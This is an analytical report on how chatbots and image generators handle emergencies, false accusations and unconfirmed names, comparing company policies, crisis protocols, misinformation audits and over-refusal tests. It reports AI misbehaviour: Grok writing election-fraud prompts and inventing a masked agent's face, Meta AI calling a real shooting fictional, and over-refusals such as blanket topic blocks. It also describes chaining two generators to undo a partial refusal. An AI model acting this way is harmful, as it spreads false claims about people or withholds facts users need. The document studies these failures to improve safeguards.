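AI companies set rules at several levels. A usage policy tells users what they may do, and those who break it can lose their accounts. Some companies also publish a description of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet follow it fully. Companies also use filters to check individual requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on an image generator released in September 2026, describes one check before a request reaches the generator, another on the text and any uploaded pictures, and a third on the finished image.

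The table compares usage policies and includes other rules where they concern emergencies. The policies have different dates, and companies revise them often. OpenAI's changelog, for example, has 14 entries since February 2021.

| Company and date of policy | Private information and faces | Depicting real people | Deception and defamation | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No profiling people or distributing their private information without authorization; no real-time biometric identification in public | No likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Bans defamation, deceit and impersonation | No specific rule |
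| Anthropic, September 2025 | No obtaining private contact details, health data or biometric data without permission | No impersonation without consent | Bans misleading information about a person | A separate document tells Claude to give basic safety information when a life is at risk |
| Google, December 2024 | No use of personal data or biometrics without legally required consent | No impersonation meant to deceive | Bans fraud and several kinds of deception | Separate guidelines tell Gemini not to produce false disaster alerts or invented news of violence |
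| Meta, April 2025, for its downloadable Llama models | No collecting or inferring private information, including identity, without a legal right | No impersonation without consent | Bans defamation and disinformation | No specific rule for models; a crisis protocol for its social networks |
| xAI, January 2025 | No violating a person's privacy | No violating publicity rights; no pornographic likenesses | Bans fraud and scams | No specific rule |

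Most of these rules would cover a request for the nephew's address from a man with a grudge. OpenAI's ban on real-time biometric identification does not clearly apply to the doorbell camera image, which was saved the day before. Anthropic's developer guide is more direct, stating that Claude refuses to name people in images.

Rules about likeness also fit the Minneapolis case poorly. Grok invented the face it drew under the agent's mask, so it was not really his likeness, and nobody had asked for a picture of the gun shop owner who resembled the drawn face. A ban on defamation might cover the result, but when Grok drew the face, nobody knew whom people would accuse. A rule against inventing hidden parts of a face would have applied as soon as the user made the request.

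The emergency rules from Google and Anthropic are useful but narrow, and neither covers what to do with an unconfirmed name. Google's rule is about false alarms. Anthropic's is in its constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should act, and businesses that build products on Claude cannot turn the rule off. If Marta's neighbour asked her bank's chatbot, built on Claude, about someone in the river, it should still tell her to call the emergency services.

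One of OpenAI's rules could also hinder a search for a missing person. The company prohibits law enforcement uses that it has not reviewed and approved, though it grants particular partners exceptions case by case. A police force that wanted ChatGPT to sort 1,000 tips during a search might have to ask OpenAI first. There are good reasons to review police use of AI, but police need to get approval in advance.

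Courts have applied defamation law to chatbots in only a few cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented a story that a radio host had embezzled money. The judge noted that ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The host had also failed to show fault or damage. A bystander whom a chatbot names during a manhunt might have a stronger case, because readers may believe the answer, the harm may be obvious, and private people need to prove less fault than public figures. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false claim by Grok about a campaign group's funding. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but courts have not settled whether it also protects a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes.

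### OpenAI's policy on public figures

In 2024, Google and OpenAI did not allow AI-generated images of public figures, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). OpenAI changed its approach in March 2025, when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behavior, wrote in the blog post *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI would stop refusing whole categories of sensitive requests and concentrate on those likely to cause actual harm.

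One of Jang's reasons was that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create, and often fail to foresee good uses. Another was that what refusals prevent is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the jokes and ideas that people never got to make. Jang also said that a refusal can be insulting, as when an earlier model declined to make someone in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavier was offensive. OpenAI kept stricter limits for minors.

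OpenAI created an opt-out list for public figures so it would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. The list works reasonably well for a senator with a staff, but it would not have helped the people wrongly accused after Bondi or Minneapolis, who had no reason to expect anyone would want a picture of them. A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

OpenAI's rules for editing photos were stricter. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), updated that July, prohibited editing images of any real person without explicit consent. In principle, this covered the nephew as well as the president, but a filter cannot determine from a photo whether the person in it has agreed to the edit.

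In October 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked each of six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. ChatGPT depicted about half of them, Grok all 15, and Meta's AI all except Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini had recently begun to allow realistic images of several public figures. Sora, OpenAI's new video app, was the most restrictive and showed people only if they had opted in. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people at launch, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

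Later that month, OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that OpenAI said a public figure or their family should have the final say over how that person's likeness is used. In March, OpenAI had emphasized the freedom of the person making the image.

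OpenAI's current usage policy requires consent to depict real people, including famous ones, only if the result could pass as authentic. It therefore usually allows a cartoon of a politician, but not a realistic fake arrest photo. The system card for Images 2.5 states that deepfakes of real people, places or events violate the policy, so the rule also covers a fake crime scene with no recognisable people in it. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6.

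### Meta's use of Instagram pictures

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, a generator that could use the profile pictures of people with public Instagram accounts without telling them. It was available in the Meta AI app, on the web, in WhatsApp and, for US users, in Instagram Stories. People could opt out through a setting separate from the one that makes an account private, according to Inland News Today's *Outcry as Meta lets users make AI images* (2026), a republished BBC report.

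Critics objected immediately, with the campaign group Foxglove calling the tool an "obvious recipe for disaster" and Privacy International saying AI companies were treating people's images as raw material. At the time, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, was investigating X over the use of Grok to create and share altered images of real people without their consent.

In an emergency, a tool that can look up profile pictures makes it easier to create a convincing picture of a particular person at a crime scene. Without such pictures, an image generator usually can't reproduce a private person's face. One drew strangers in place of the two Cleveland police officers, for example. In the Tow Center's test, Grok and Meta AI failed to produce a good likeness even of Zohran Mamdani, a candidate for mayor of New York. People can still be falsely accused without an accurate likeness.

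An opt-out setting is of little use to someone whom strangers accuse at 10 p.m. He would have to learn about the accusation, know that the tool exists, and find the setting before anyone made a picture. Opting out afterwards would not remove copies that people had already shared. An opt-in setting would have protected people who had never heard of Meta's tool.

### Two tests with fake election images

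Written rules don't show what a generator will produce. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators with false election stories in spring 2026 and again that October.

For the first test, the researchers asked chatbots for advice on making convincing content, then for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots gave the advice but refused to write the prompts. Grok wrote them, after noting that some could lead to civil unrest. In one exchange, it replied that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, described the test in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

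Every image generator made at least some deceptive material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples: a picture of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a picture of a fabricated raid on a voter registration drive, and a fake government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

Some refusals were only partial and easy to undo. Runway, an image and video generator, made a picture of someone tampering with mail but showed ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. A slower version of ChatGPT would make the government memo only with a watermark saying it was fictional and with "Department of Hypothetical Security" as the agency. A faster version removed the watermark and changed the agency to the Department of Homeland Security.

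In October the researchers ran the image prompts again. Only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). ChatGPT now responded to election fraud prompts with cartoons, and its slower version refused to make the memo. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures were more realistic and had only an invisible watermark, having lost the visible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other generators had changed little.

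OpenAI's improvement was deliberate. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), two weeks before the election, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use a cartoon style for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. The company wanted to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and commentary. The same reasoning applies to images of a bombing or a missing child.

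The improvement did not extend to all false election images. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that, in a test later that month, OpenAI's new generator made images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, the system showed users a prohibited image in response to only 0.35 percent of political prompts, even though the testers had written the prompts to provoke one. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI counted only images that broke its own policy. A false image of a candidate may not count as a failure if OpenAI's automated grader classifies it as acceptable satire.

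Even a low failure rate can matter when a tool is used at large scale. OpenAI reports a failure rate of 1.64 percent for a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. People make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 100,000 were for a prohibited picture of a real person in the news, there would be 40,000 such requests a week, and about 656 would succeed at that failure rate. The one-in-100,000 figure is hypothetical, and ordinary requests are probably easier to block than OpenAI's test prompts. But a single fake face can start a false accusation, as probably happened in Minneapolis.

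### How much do election tests tell us about emergencies?

Election fakes and emergency fakes both seem to offer evidence for a story people already half believe. Norden expects false election claims to repeat themes from earlier years, much as rumors after a shooting do. The tests also found weaknesses that aren't specific to elections, such as refusals that a second tool can undo. If one generator deliberately blurs a face, for example, a user could ask another to sharpen it.

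Elections are easier to prepare for than emergencies because everyone knows the date and officials publish the voting rules in advance, while no organisation knows beforehand who will go missing in a disaster. OpenAI arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts and for Democracy Works, a nonprofit, to supply voting information.

Election prompts are also easier to recognise, because words such as "ballot" are a clue to what the user wants. A request to "make this man's face clearer" has no such clue, and the uploaded picture may show only a man in the rain. Many emergency fakes begin with a real photo, whereas the Brennan Center's published examples are mostly invented scenes without a named private person. NewsGuard's test is closer to an emergency case because it involved real people, but they were candidates for public office.

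The election results suggest that safeguards will be weaker in emergencies, because companies did poorly even with months to prepare. But a filter that misses a fake ballot might still catch an edited photo of a private person. To find out, researchers would have to test the generators with masked faces, doorbell stills and invented sightings of missing people, using actors who had agreed to take part.

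### Who can declare a crisis?

Social media companies and governments already have crisis protocols, which are rules that an organisation switches on for an emergency and later switches off. Several date from 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017, created a system with several levels of response to attacks. The highest is for attacks in which the perpetrator or an accomplice has filmed or streamed the killing and the footage is spreading online. At that level, GIFCT alerts its members and helps them share hashes, digital fingerprints that let other companies find copies of the footage without exchanging the video. Each company still decides what to remove.

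The Christchurch Call is a voluntary agreement that the leaders of New Zealand and France launched two months after the Christchurch attack. It includes arrangements that link the separate crisis procedures of governments and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in 2023. The agreement covers terrorist and violent extremist content but does not address the misidentification of people.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has two crisis provisions for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The first lets the Commission require them to assess whether their services are making a crisis worse and to take proportionate measures. The Commission can do this only if a board of national regulators recommends it and there is a serious threat to public security or health in all or a significant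 part of the EU. The second covers voluntary protocols that the Commission and companies draw up in advance, which can include displaying official information prominently and naming a contact person for the crisis.

| Protocol | Who declares a crisis | What changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's highest level | GIFCT | Members receive alerts and share hashes of the attacker's footage | When GIFCT judges that the footage is no longer spreading significantly |
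| Christchurch Call | Each government or company, under its own procedures | Participants share information and coordinate their responses | No fixed limit |
| Digital Services Act, mandatory measures | The European Commission, on the board's recommendation | Platforms assess risks, choose measures and report on them | Within three months, with one possible extension of up to three months |
| Digital Services Act, voluntary protocols | Whoever the protocol specifies | Platforms take the measures agreed in advance | When the measures are no longer strictly necessary |

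The mandatory measures in the European rules apply to a chatbot provider only if its service is part of a designated platform or search engine. Some chatbots may meet this condition. Grok operates inside X, which the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation.

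None of these protocols would have helped Marta much. Her disappearance does not threaten public security, and there is no attacker's video. Even the Brown shooting would probably not have met GIFCT's highest test, because the footage that mattered showed a suspect nobody could identify. Existing protocols are designed for large crises or for real footage that should not spread, but a chatbot often has to deal with a small event and a claim that may be false.

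### Could a chatbot developer use such a switch?

A developer could write its own protocol with a lower threshold. During an emergency, it could have the chatbot search more often, give priority to recent official notices, and withhold unconfirmed names. Developers have already improvised restrictions, as when Meta AI declined to answer questions about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024. A written protocol would at least let the developer test its restrictions before an emergency.

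A company could easily activate a crisis protocol too late. Meta has had one for its social networks since 2022, but after the Southport stabbings on 29 July 2024, it did not activate the protocol for the United Kingdom until 6 August. By then the false name for the attacker had been circulating for eight days and rioting had spread to many towns. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, later criticised the company for acting too slowly. False claims often spread much faster than that, and a committee would have trouble meeting in time to respond. In Boston, accusations against the missing student rose sharply within twenty minutes, and Brown University withdrew its false announcement of an arrest after 21 minutes.

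A developer could instead have a system switch the rules on automatically when many people start asking about the same person. This would be faster, but it would produce false alarms. Suppose the system monitors questions about a million private people, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance per day of a sudden increase in questions for a harmless reason, such as winning a local prize. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten of these people are in real emergencies that day and the system detects all of them, about 99 percent of its alarms are still false. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but might miss Marta, whose neighbours may ask only 30 questions between them.

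Leaving the decision to governments could let them suppress accurate information. If the Department of Homeland Security had been able to declare a crisis in Minneapolis and stop chatbots from naming anyone it had not confirmed, it could have kept them from repeating the agent's name, which reporters had correctly established. Developers also can't assume that official information is reliable. Norden told Hendrix that he did not know what chatbots should do if agencies they had previously relied on began publishing false information. A government request could prompt a developer to review an event, but the developer should make the decision itself and publish its reasons.

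It is also hard to know when the rules should end. The European limit of three months would have been far too long for questions about the first man detained after the Brown shooting, whom police released within a day. A limit of one week would have been too short in Calgary, where the search for the boy lasted almost two weeks. An expiry date prevents temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, but a developer could also end them early once the relevant facts are established. If the police identify a gunman while some of his victims are still unnamed, the restrictions on his name could end first.

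The stricter the rules, the more a wrong decision matters. If the switch only makes a chatbot run another search, a thousand false alarms a day waste some computing power. But if it blocks all questions about a person, they could keep people from learning about a missing relative or an official under investigation. Some protections don't need a switch. A chatbot should never present a guess about a murderer's identity as fact, and a permanent rule against this would cover Marta's nephew on Wednesday morning, before anyone at the company had heard of him.

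## When does refusing to answer prevent harm, and what does it cost?

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Meta then stopped its chatbot, Meta AI, from answering questions about the attack. This probably kept the chatbot from repeating some rumors, but it also made people suspect that Meta was hiding something. Meta reversed the decision about two weeks later.

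### Meta AI and the attack on Trump

Meta had a sensible reason for the block. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, explained that the first reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories, so the company programmed Meta AI to reply that it couldn't provide any information.

Some questions got past the block. Cercone and Swann (2024), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe a screenshot in which a user asked why Meta AI had so much information about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign but not about the attempt on Trump's life. Meta AI replied that the attempt was "a fictional event". The question mentioned the shooting only in passing, which may be why it wasn't blocked. Kaplan acknowledged that Meta AI had denied the attack in a small number of cases.

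In an election year, even the intended reply led some people to assume that Meta AI was refusing for political reasons. On 28 July an X user shared an exchange in which the chatbot declined to discuss the shooting, saying that it did not always have the latest information. It then gave a detailed answer about Harris's campaign, which had begun eight days after the shooting, so missing information was clearly not the real reason. On 30 July Trump urged his supporters to "go after" Meta and Google. Kaplan denied any bias that day but wrote that Meta should have updated the chatbot's answers sooner. By then, the chatbot was giving PolitiFact's staff ordinary summaries of the attack.

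Accusations of censorship had begun much earlier. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) found three X accounts that posted the same screenshot of a Meta AI reply, which said it had searched for news of Trump and found nothing about an attempt on his life that day. Together the posts got more than 175,000 views, and one blamed the "Deep state". The search may have failed, but readers could not tell that from a deliberate block.

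Blocking a whole topic withholds settled facts along with open questions. It was soon clear that someone had shot at Trump, though not why, and Meta AI withheld both. If 10,000 people each ask a chatbot a question during a shooting and 300 ask for the gunman's name, blocking the topic prevents at most 300 wrong names but leaves the other 9,700 questions unanswered, including whether it is safe to go outside. Blocking only unconfirmed names would prevent the same errors and still let the chatbot answer those other questions.

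Blocks can also stay in place after they stop being useful. Google's autocomplete did not suggest searches about the assassination attempt on Trump because of protections related to political violence that Google admitted were out of date. People could still find the news by typing the full search, so they lost much less than Meta AI's users did.

Answering freely also had drawbacks. The day after the shooting, an X user reported asking Grok how likely it was that the gunman had also appeared in a video by the investment company BlackRock. Grok supposedly replied that the odds of a coincidence were extremely low. DFRLab found that the user presented this reply as evidence of an "inside job" in a post that got more than 428,000 views.

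### Fewer refusals and more false answers

Other chatbots besides Meta AI also avoided the news in 2024. That August, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating at the time. The chatbots gave no real answer 31 percent of the time, debunked the claim 51 percent of the time and repeated it 18 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). A year later they answered every question, but 35 percent of their answers repeated the false claim. NewsGuard attributes the increase to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions but began to rely on bad sources.

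When chatbots refuse less often, they give more false answers even if their error rate stays the same. In 2024, chatbots answered 69 of every 100 questions and got 18 of those wrong, an error rate of 26 percent. At that rate, answering all 100 would have produced 26 false answers. Fewer refusals therefore explain about 8 points of the 17-point rise in false answers. The other 9 need another explanation, such as worse sources or harder claims.

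This calculation assumes that the questions chatbots declined were no harder than the ones they answered. If they had been declining the hardest ones, the drop in refusals could explain more of the 17 points. It would explain all 17 if the chatbots got 55 percent of the formerly declined questions wrong.

NewsGuard (2025) notes that the chatbots' failure rate, which counts both false answers and non-answers, fell from 49 to 35 percent. For every 100 questions, the chatbots gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

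The average combines very different results from each company. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to replace with answers, yet a year later it repeated almost half of the claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reported that Claude's rate of false answers did not change. The year-to-year comparison also depends on which months are compared. The table shows six of NewsGuard's monthly audits, and the last column is calculated from its figures.

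| Month | Non-answers | False answers | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Chatbots did worse in NewsGuard's first audit (2024), published that July, than in its audit a year later, although they declined far more questions in the first. Comparing the two audits would suggest that fewer refusals had made chatbots more reliable. False answers also stayed at 18 percent in NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), while non-answers fell by 11 points in a month.

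These swings are not surprising in such a small test. Each chatbot answers only 30 prompts a month, three for each of ten claims. Gemini's rise from 7 to 17 percent between the two Augusts amounts to three more false answers. The claims also change every month.

A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* come from a "malign actor" who wants false material and sometimes tries to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbot declines without refuting the claim, NewsGuard records a non-answer, which counts as a failure, even though declining to write propaganda may be the right response. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that real users include people with such aims. That is a good reason to include them, but it means the overall rate doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

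The monthly reports are more useful for showing when chatbots go wrong. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, six of 11 chatbots repeated a claim that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) explain in *AI False Claims Monitor* that people had misread a flight-tracking map and that reliable newspapers had carried the story. NewsGuard asked the tracking company, which the chatbots could not do, and the company confirmed that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace.

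Full Fact found a similar pattern in 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing fact-checks of them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. After publication, some models answered correctly, often citing Full Fact, while others repeated their errors. Google objected that some of the models were out of date, and OpenAI said the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Still, both tests suggest that refusing to answer prevents the most harm before anyone has checked a claim, and that once reliable reports exist, it mainly keeps them from users.

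### How sure should a chatbot be before it names someone?

Whether a chatbot should name a suspect depends on how likely the name is to be right and on what follows if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the name is right, B the benefit of giving a correct name, and H the harm of giving a wrong one. Naming the person brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H, while silence brings neither. Naming is therefore better when

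pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

If the harm of a wrong name (H) equals the benefit of a correct one (B), the chatbot needs to be more than 50 percent sure of a name before giving it. If H is 20 times B, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent. A chatbot that was 90 percent sure would then do more harm than good on average by giving the name, because 0.9B − 0.1 × 20B = −1.1B.

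The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but a high ratio is reasonable for suspects. On the first evening, a correct name mostly satisfies curiosity, while a wrong one can bring an innocent man death threats. The ratio is different when a suspect is at large and neighbours need to recognise him.

For safety information, the ratio of harm to benefit may be reversed. If a chatbot warns Marta's neighbours that their street may flood, the warning may save their lives if the flood comes and waste their evening if it doesn't. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, a warning is worth giving when the chance of a flood is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. People would learn to ignore the warnings after too many false alarms, so the real threshold is higher, but still far below the one for naming a suspect.

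The calculation so far leaves out what users would find elsewhere. If every newspaper already has the correct name, the chatbot saves its user a few seconds, and the benefit might be a tenth of B. If the wrong name appears only in one obscure thread, the chatbot adds the full harm H. With H = 20B, the threshold then rises to 20/20.1, or 99.5 percent.

In the opposite case, the wrong name is widespread and the correct one is hard to find. If the chatbot adds only a tenth of H but the whole of B, the threshold falls to about 67 percent. Developers should be wary of assuming that the chatbot adds so little harm, because a name can gain credibility each time another source repeats it. In Boston, the rumor about the missing student spread widely when people thought the police had confirmed it.

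A popular chatbot may also give the same answer to thousands of people. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a name and the chatbot's answer has a 96 percent chance of being right. There is then a 4 percent chance that all of them receive the same wrong name. On average, 400 people are misinformed, the same number as if they had asked about 10,000 different events. If each misinformed person adds an equal amount of harm, the threshold stays at 95 percent. But a crowd can do things that a few scattered people can't, such as finding a man's address and gathering outside his house. If this doubles the harm per user, the threshold rises to 40/41, or about 98 percent.

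Adding up users' benefits can also produce an absurd result. Suppose the harm to a wrongly accused man is a fixed total, equal to 20,000 times what one user gains from a correct name, and a million people ask. Under the formula, naming him would be justified whenever the probability that he is the right man is above 2 percent. Few people would accept that a million people's curiosity justifies accusing a man who is almost certainly innocent. A developer can avoid this by not lowering the threshold when more people ask out of curiosity.

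Estimating p is also hard for a chatbot. The best chatbot tested by Suzgun and colleagues got 95.6 percent of ordinary news questions right when given five answers to choose from, so it would barely pass a 95 percent threshold even under easy conditions. Users can't be relied on to catch the errors, since about a third of US adults who get news from chatbots struggle to tell true claims from false ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

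Developers could instead let a chatbot name someone only after an event it can look up, such as a criminal charge or a matching court record. Under this rule, the chatbot would not have named the first man detained at Brown, whom police never charged. It could have named the immigration agent in Minneapolis once reporters had matched him to court records.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

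Tests of over-refusal use safe questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as one about killing time at an airport, and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The researchers read each response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts, compared with 6.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.

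XSTest's safe questions about private information concern only public figures and fictional characters. Asked where Rishi Sunak's office was when he was Britain's prime minister, Llama 2 declined to give the location of "any specific individual", although the address, 10 Downing Street, is well known. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the model had given too much weight to the type of information requested and too little to whom it was about.

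More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download on XSTest and three other sets of prompts. On one of these, OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of harmless requests. How often a model refused these requests had almost no correlation with how often it produced harmful material.

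| Model | Refused harmless requests | Complied harmfully with toxic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen did well on both. The models tested were mostly small and older, and other language models graded their answers, but the results show that a developer can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

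Newer commercial models rarely refuse harmless questions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found substantially fewer standard refusals in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused none of the harmless test requests without extra instructions, and 0.34 percent with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site. Those instructions also raised its rate of harmless responses to dangerous requests from 94.67 to 99.53 percent, so in this test a large reduction in harmful responses came with very few unnecessary refusals.

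None of these results shows how a model treats a private person in an unfolding emergency. The Anthropic test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages but gives no separate score for live events. NewsGuard's audits use recent claims, but they count every non-answer as a failure. XSTest would also count a reply as a full refusal if it withheld a rumored name and offered the police tip line instead.

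Researchers could adapt XSTest's matched prompts by changing the time instead of the wording. They could invent a shooting and ask "Who is the gunman?" twice, first with search results from 5 p.m. that day, when the only name comes from a rumor, and then with results from the next day, which report that prosecutors have charged someone. A model would pass only if it withheld the name the first time and gave it the second, so a model that always refused or always answered would fail.

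### Who loses when a chatbot refuses

Families often want a missing relative's details to spread. In Calgary, people needed the boy's photograph and needed to know that he did not speak, because a stranger calling his name might have expected an answer. A chatbot that always treated a child's picture and health as private could not have helped his family write an appeal. They could have written one themselves, but saving even an hour may matter during a search.

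Residents' most urgent questions may be whether a gunman is still at large, which roads are open, or where to find a shelter. Answering these doesn't require naming anyone, so a filter that blocks them because they mention a shooting doesn't protect anyone from accusation and may leave someone in danger. The chatbot still has to check how old its information is, since directions from an hour ago may now lead onto a flooded road.

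Refusals that protect officials from scrutiny make reporters' work harder. Journalists identified the agent in Minneapolis by connecting an official's remark to a court case. A chatbot that declined to discuss any named officer would have been useless for that work, and afterwards it would have kept a correct name from readers. Most reporters have other ways to search court records, so a refusal may only slow them down, but a resident who wants to look into police conduct may have no newsroom to help.

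Refusing can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. After the Minneapolis shooting, someone who saw the gun shop owner's name online might have asked a chatbot whether he was the agent. If the chatbot had refused because he was a private person, it would have left the accusation uncorrected. The user already had his name, so answering that reporters had identified someone else would have exposed him little further. NewsGuard's decision to count non-answers as failures makes sense in such a case.

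A chatbot needs evidence to deny an accusation as well as to repeat one. On the first evening, the chatbot could not have known that the gun shop owner was innocent, but it could have said that no official or reliable source had named him. A rule against naming suspects should not stop a chatbot from correcting a user who names the wrong person.

The harm from refusing to answer is hard to see. A wrongly accused man may sue or speak to the press, but a resident who asks about a road and gets no answer usually closes the chat. Joanne Jang made a similar point about OpenAI's refusals to generate images. After an emergency, developers could measure some of this harm by reviewing a sample of refused requests and checking how many had a safe and useful answer when the user asked.

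### Will users turn to another model?

One objection to refusal is that users will ask a less careful chatbot instead. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the rate of false answers ranged from 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40 percent (Euronews, 2025). Search engines are not a safe fallback either, since NPR found that they left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. But these tests compare answers and don't track where users go after a refusal.

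Whether refusing prevents harm depends on how many people then look elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask a careful chatbot about a claim. Its answers would mislead 10 percent of them, and other sources would mislead 35 percent of the people who turned to them. If the chatbot answers, 100 people are misled. If it refuses and half of the 1,000 look elsewhere, 175 are misled. Refusing reduces the number only if fewer than about 29 percent look elsewhere (10 divided by 35).

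The result changes when nobody has the facts. If the careful chatbot would mislead 30 percent of users and the alternatives 35 percent, refusing reduces the number of people misled unless more than about 86 percent of users look elsewhere. The objection to refusing is therefore strongest when one chatbot is clearly better than its rivals, and weakest in the first hours of an emergency, when all the chatbots may be relying on the same rumor.

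A developer is responsible for its own chatbot's answers even if a rival's chatbot would give the name. If every company used a worse rival as an excuse, no chatbot would ever withhold a false name. Some users will also give up after a refusal, and even a small drop in sharing can greatly limit a rumor's spread. In the earlier example of the rumor about Marta's nephew, reducing the average number of new sharers per person from 1.5 to 1.2 cut the total from about 1,520 to 311.

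Refusals are less likely to stop determined users, especially those who want pictures, because they can try another tool. In the Brennan Center's test, one image generator left the ballots out of a fake election scene, but another added them. Many people who share a false face or name are not that determined, however. In Minneapolis, users could ask Grok to remove the agent's mask in the same place where they were already discussing him. If Grok had refused, having to open another app and upload the picture again would have deterred some of them.

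Refusals also do less harm when users can easily go elsewhere, as when a resident can get the shelter's address from the city's website. They do the most harm to people who can't easily switch, such as someone with a failing phone battery or a reader whose language has few good sources, so these people need some help in the first reply.

Search engines have an advantage here because they can withhold an AI summary and still show users the ordinary links. After NPR showed Microsoft questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered badly, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. The linked pages can be wrong too, but a chatbot that won't name a suspect could at least link to the latest police notice.

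## What can a model do between answering and refusing?

When a chatbot should not answer in full, it can give a partial response, such as a link to the latest police notice. The table lists seven partial responses, using the search for Marta as the example.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give confirmed facts with times and sources | "In an appeal at 9:15 a.m., police gave her last known location as the bus stop, at 6:40 p.m. on Tuesday." | The facts may be out of date when the user reads them |
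| Correct a false premise | "Police have not said that anyone harmed her." | The chatbot has to notice the premise |
| Withhold only the name | Reports what police have said about the rumor without naming the nephew | Other details may identify him |
| Ask the purpose | "Do you want to report a sighting or join the search?" | Users can lie, and some questions are intrusive |
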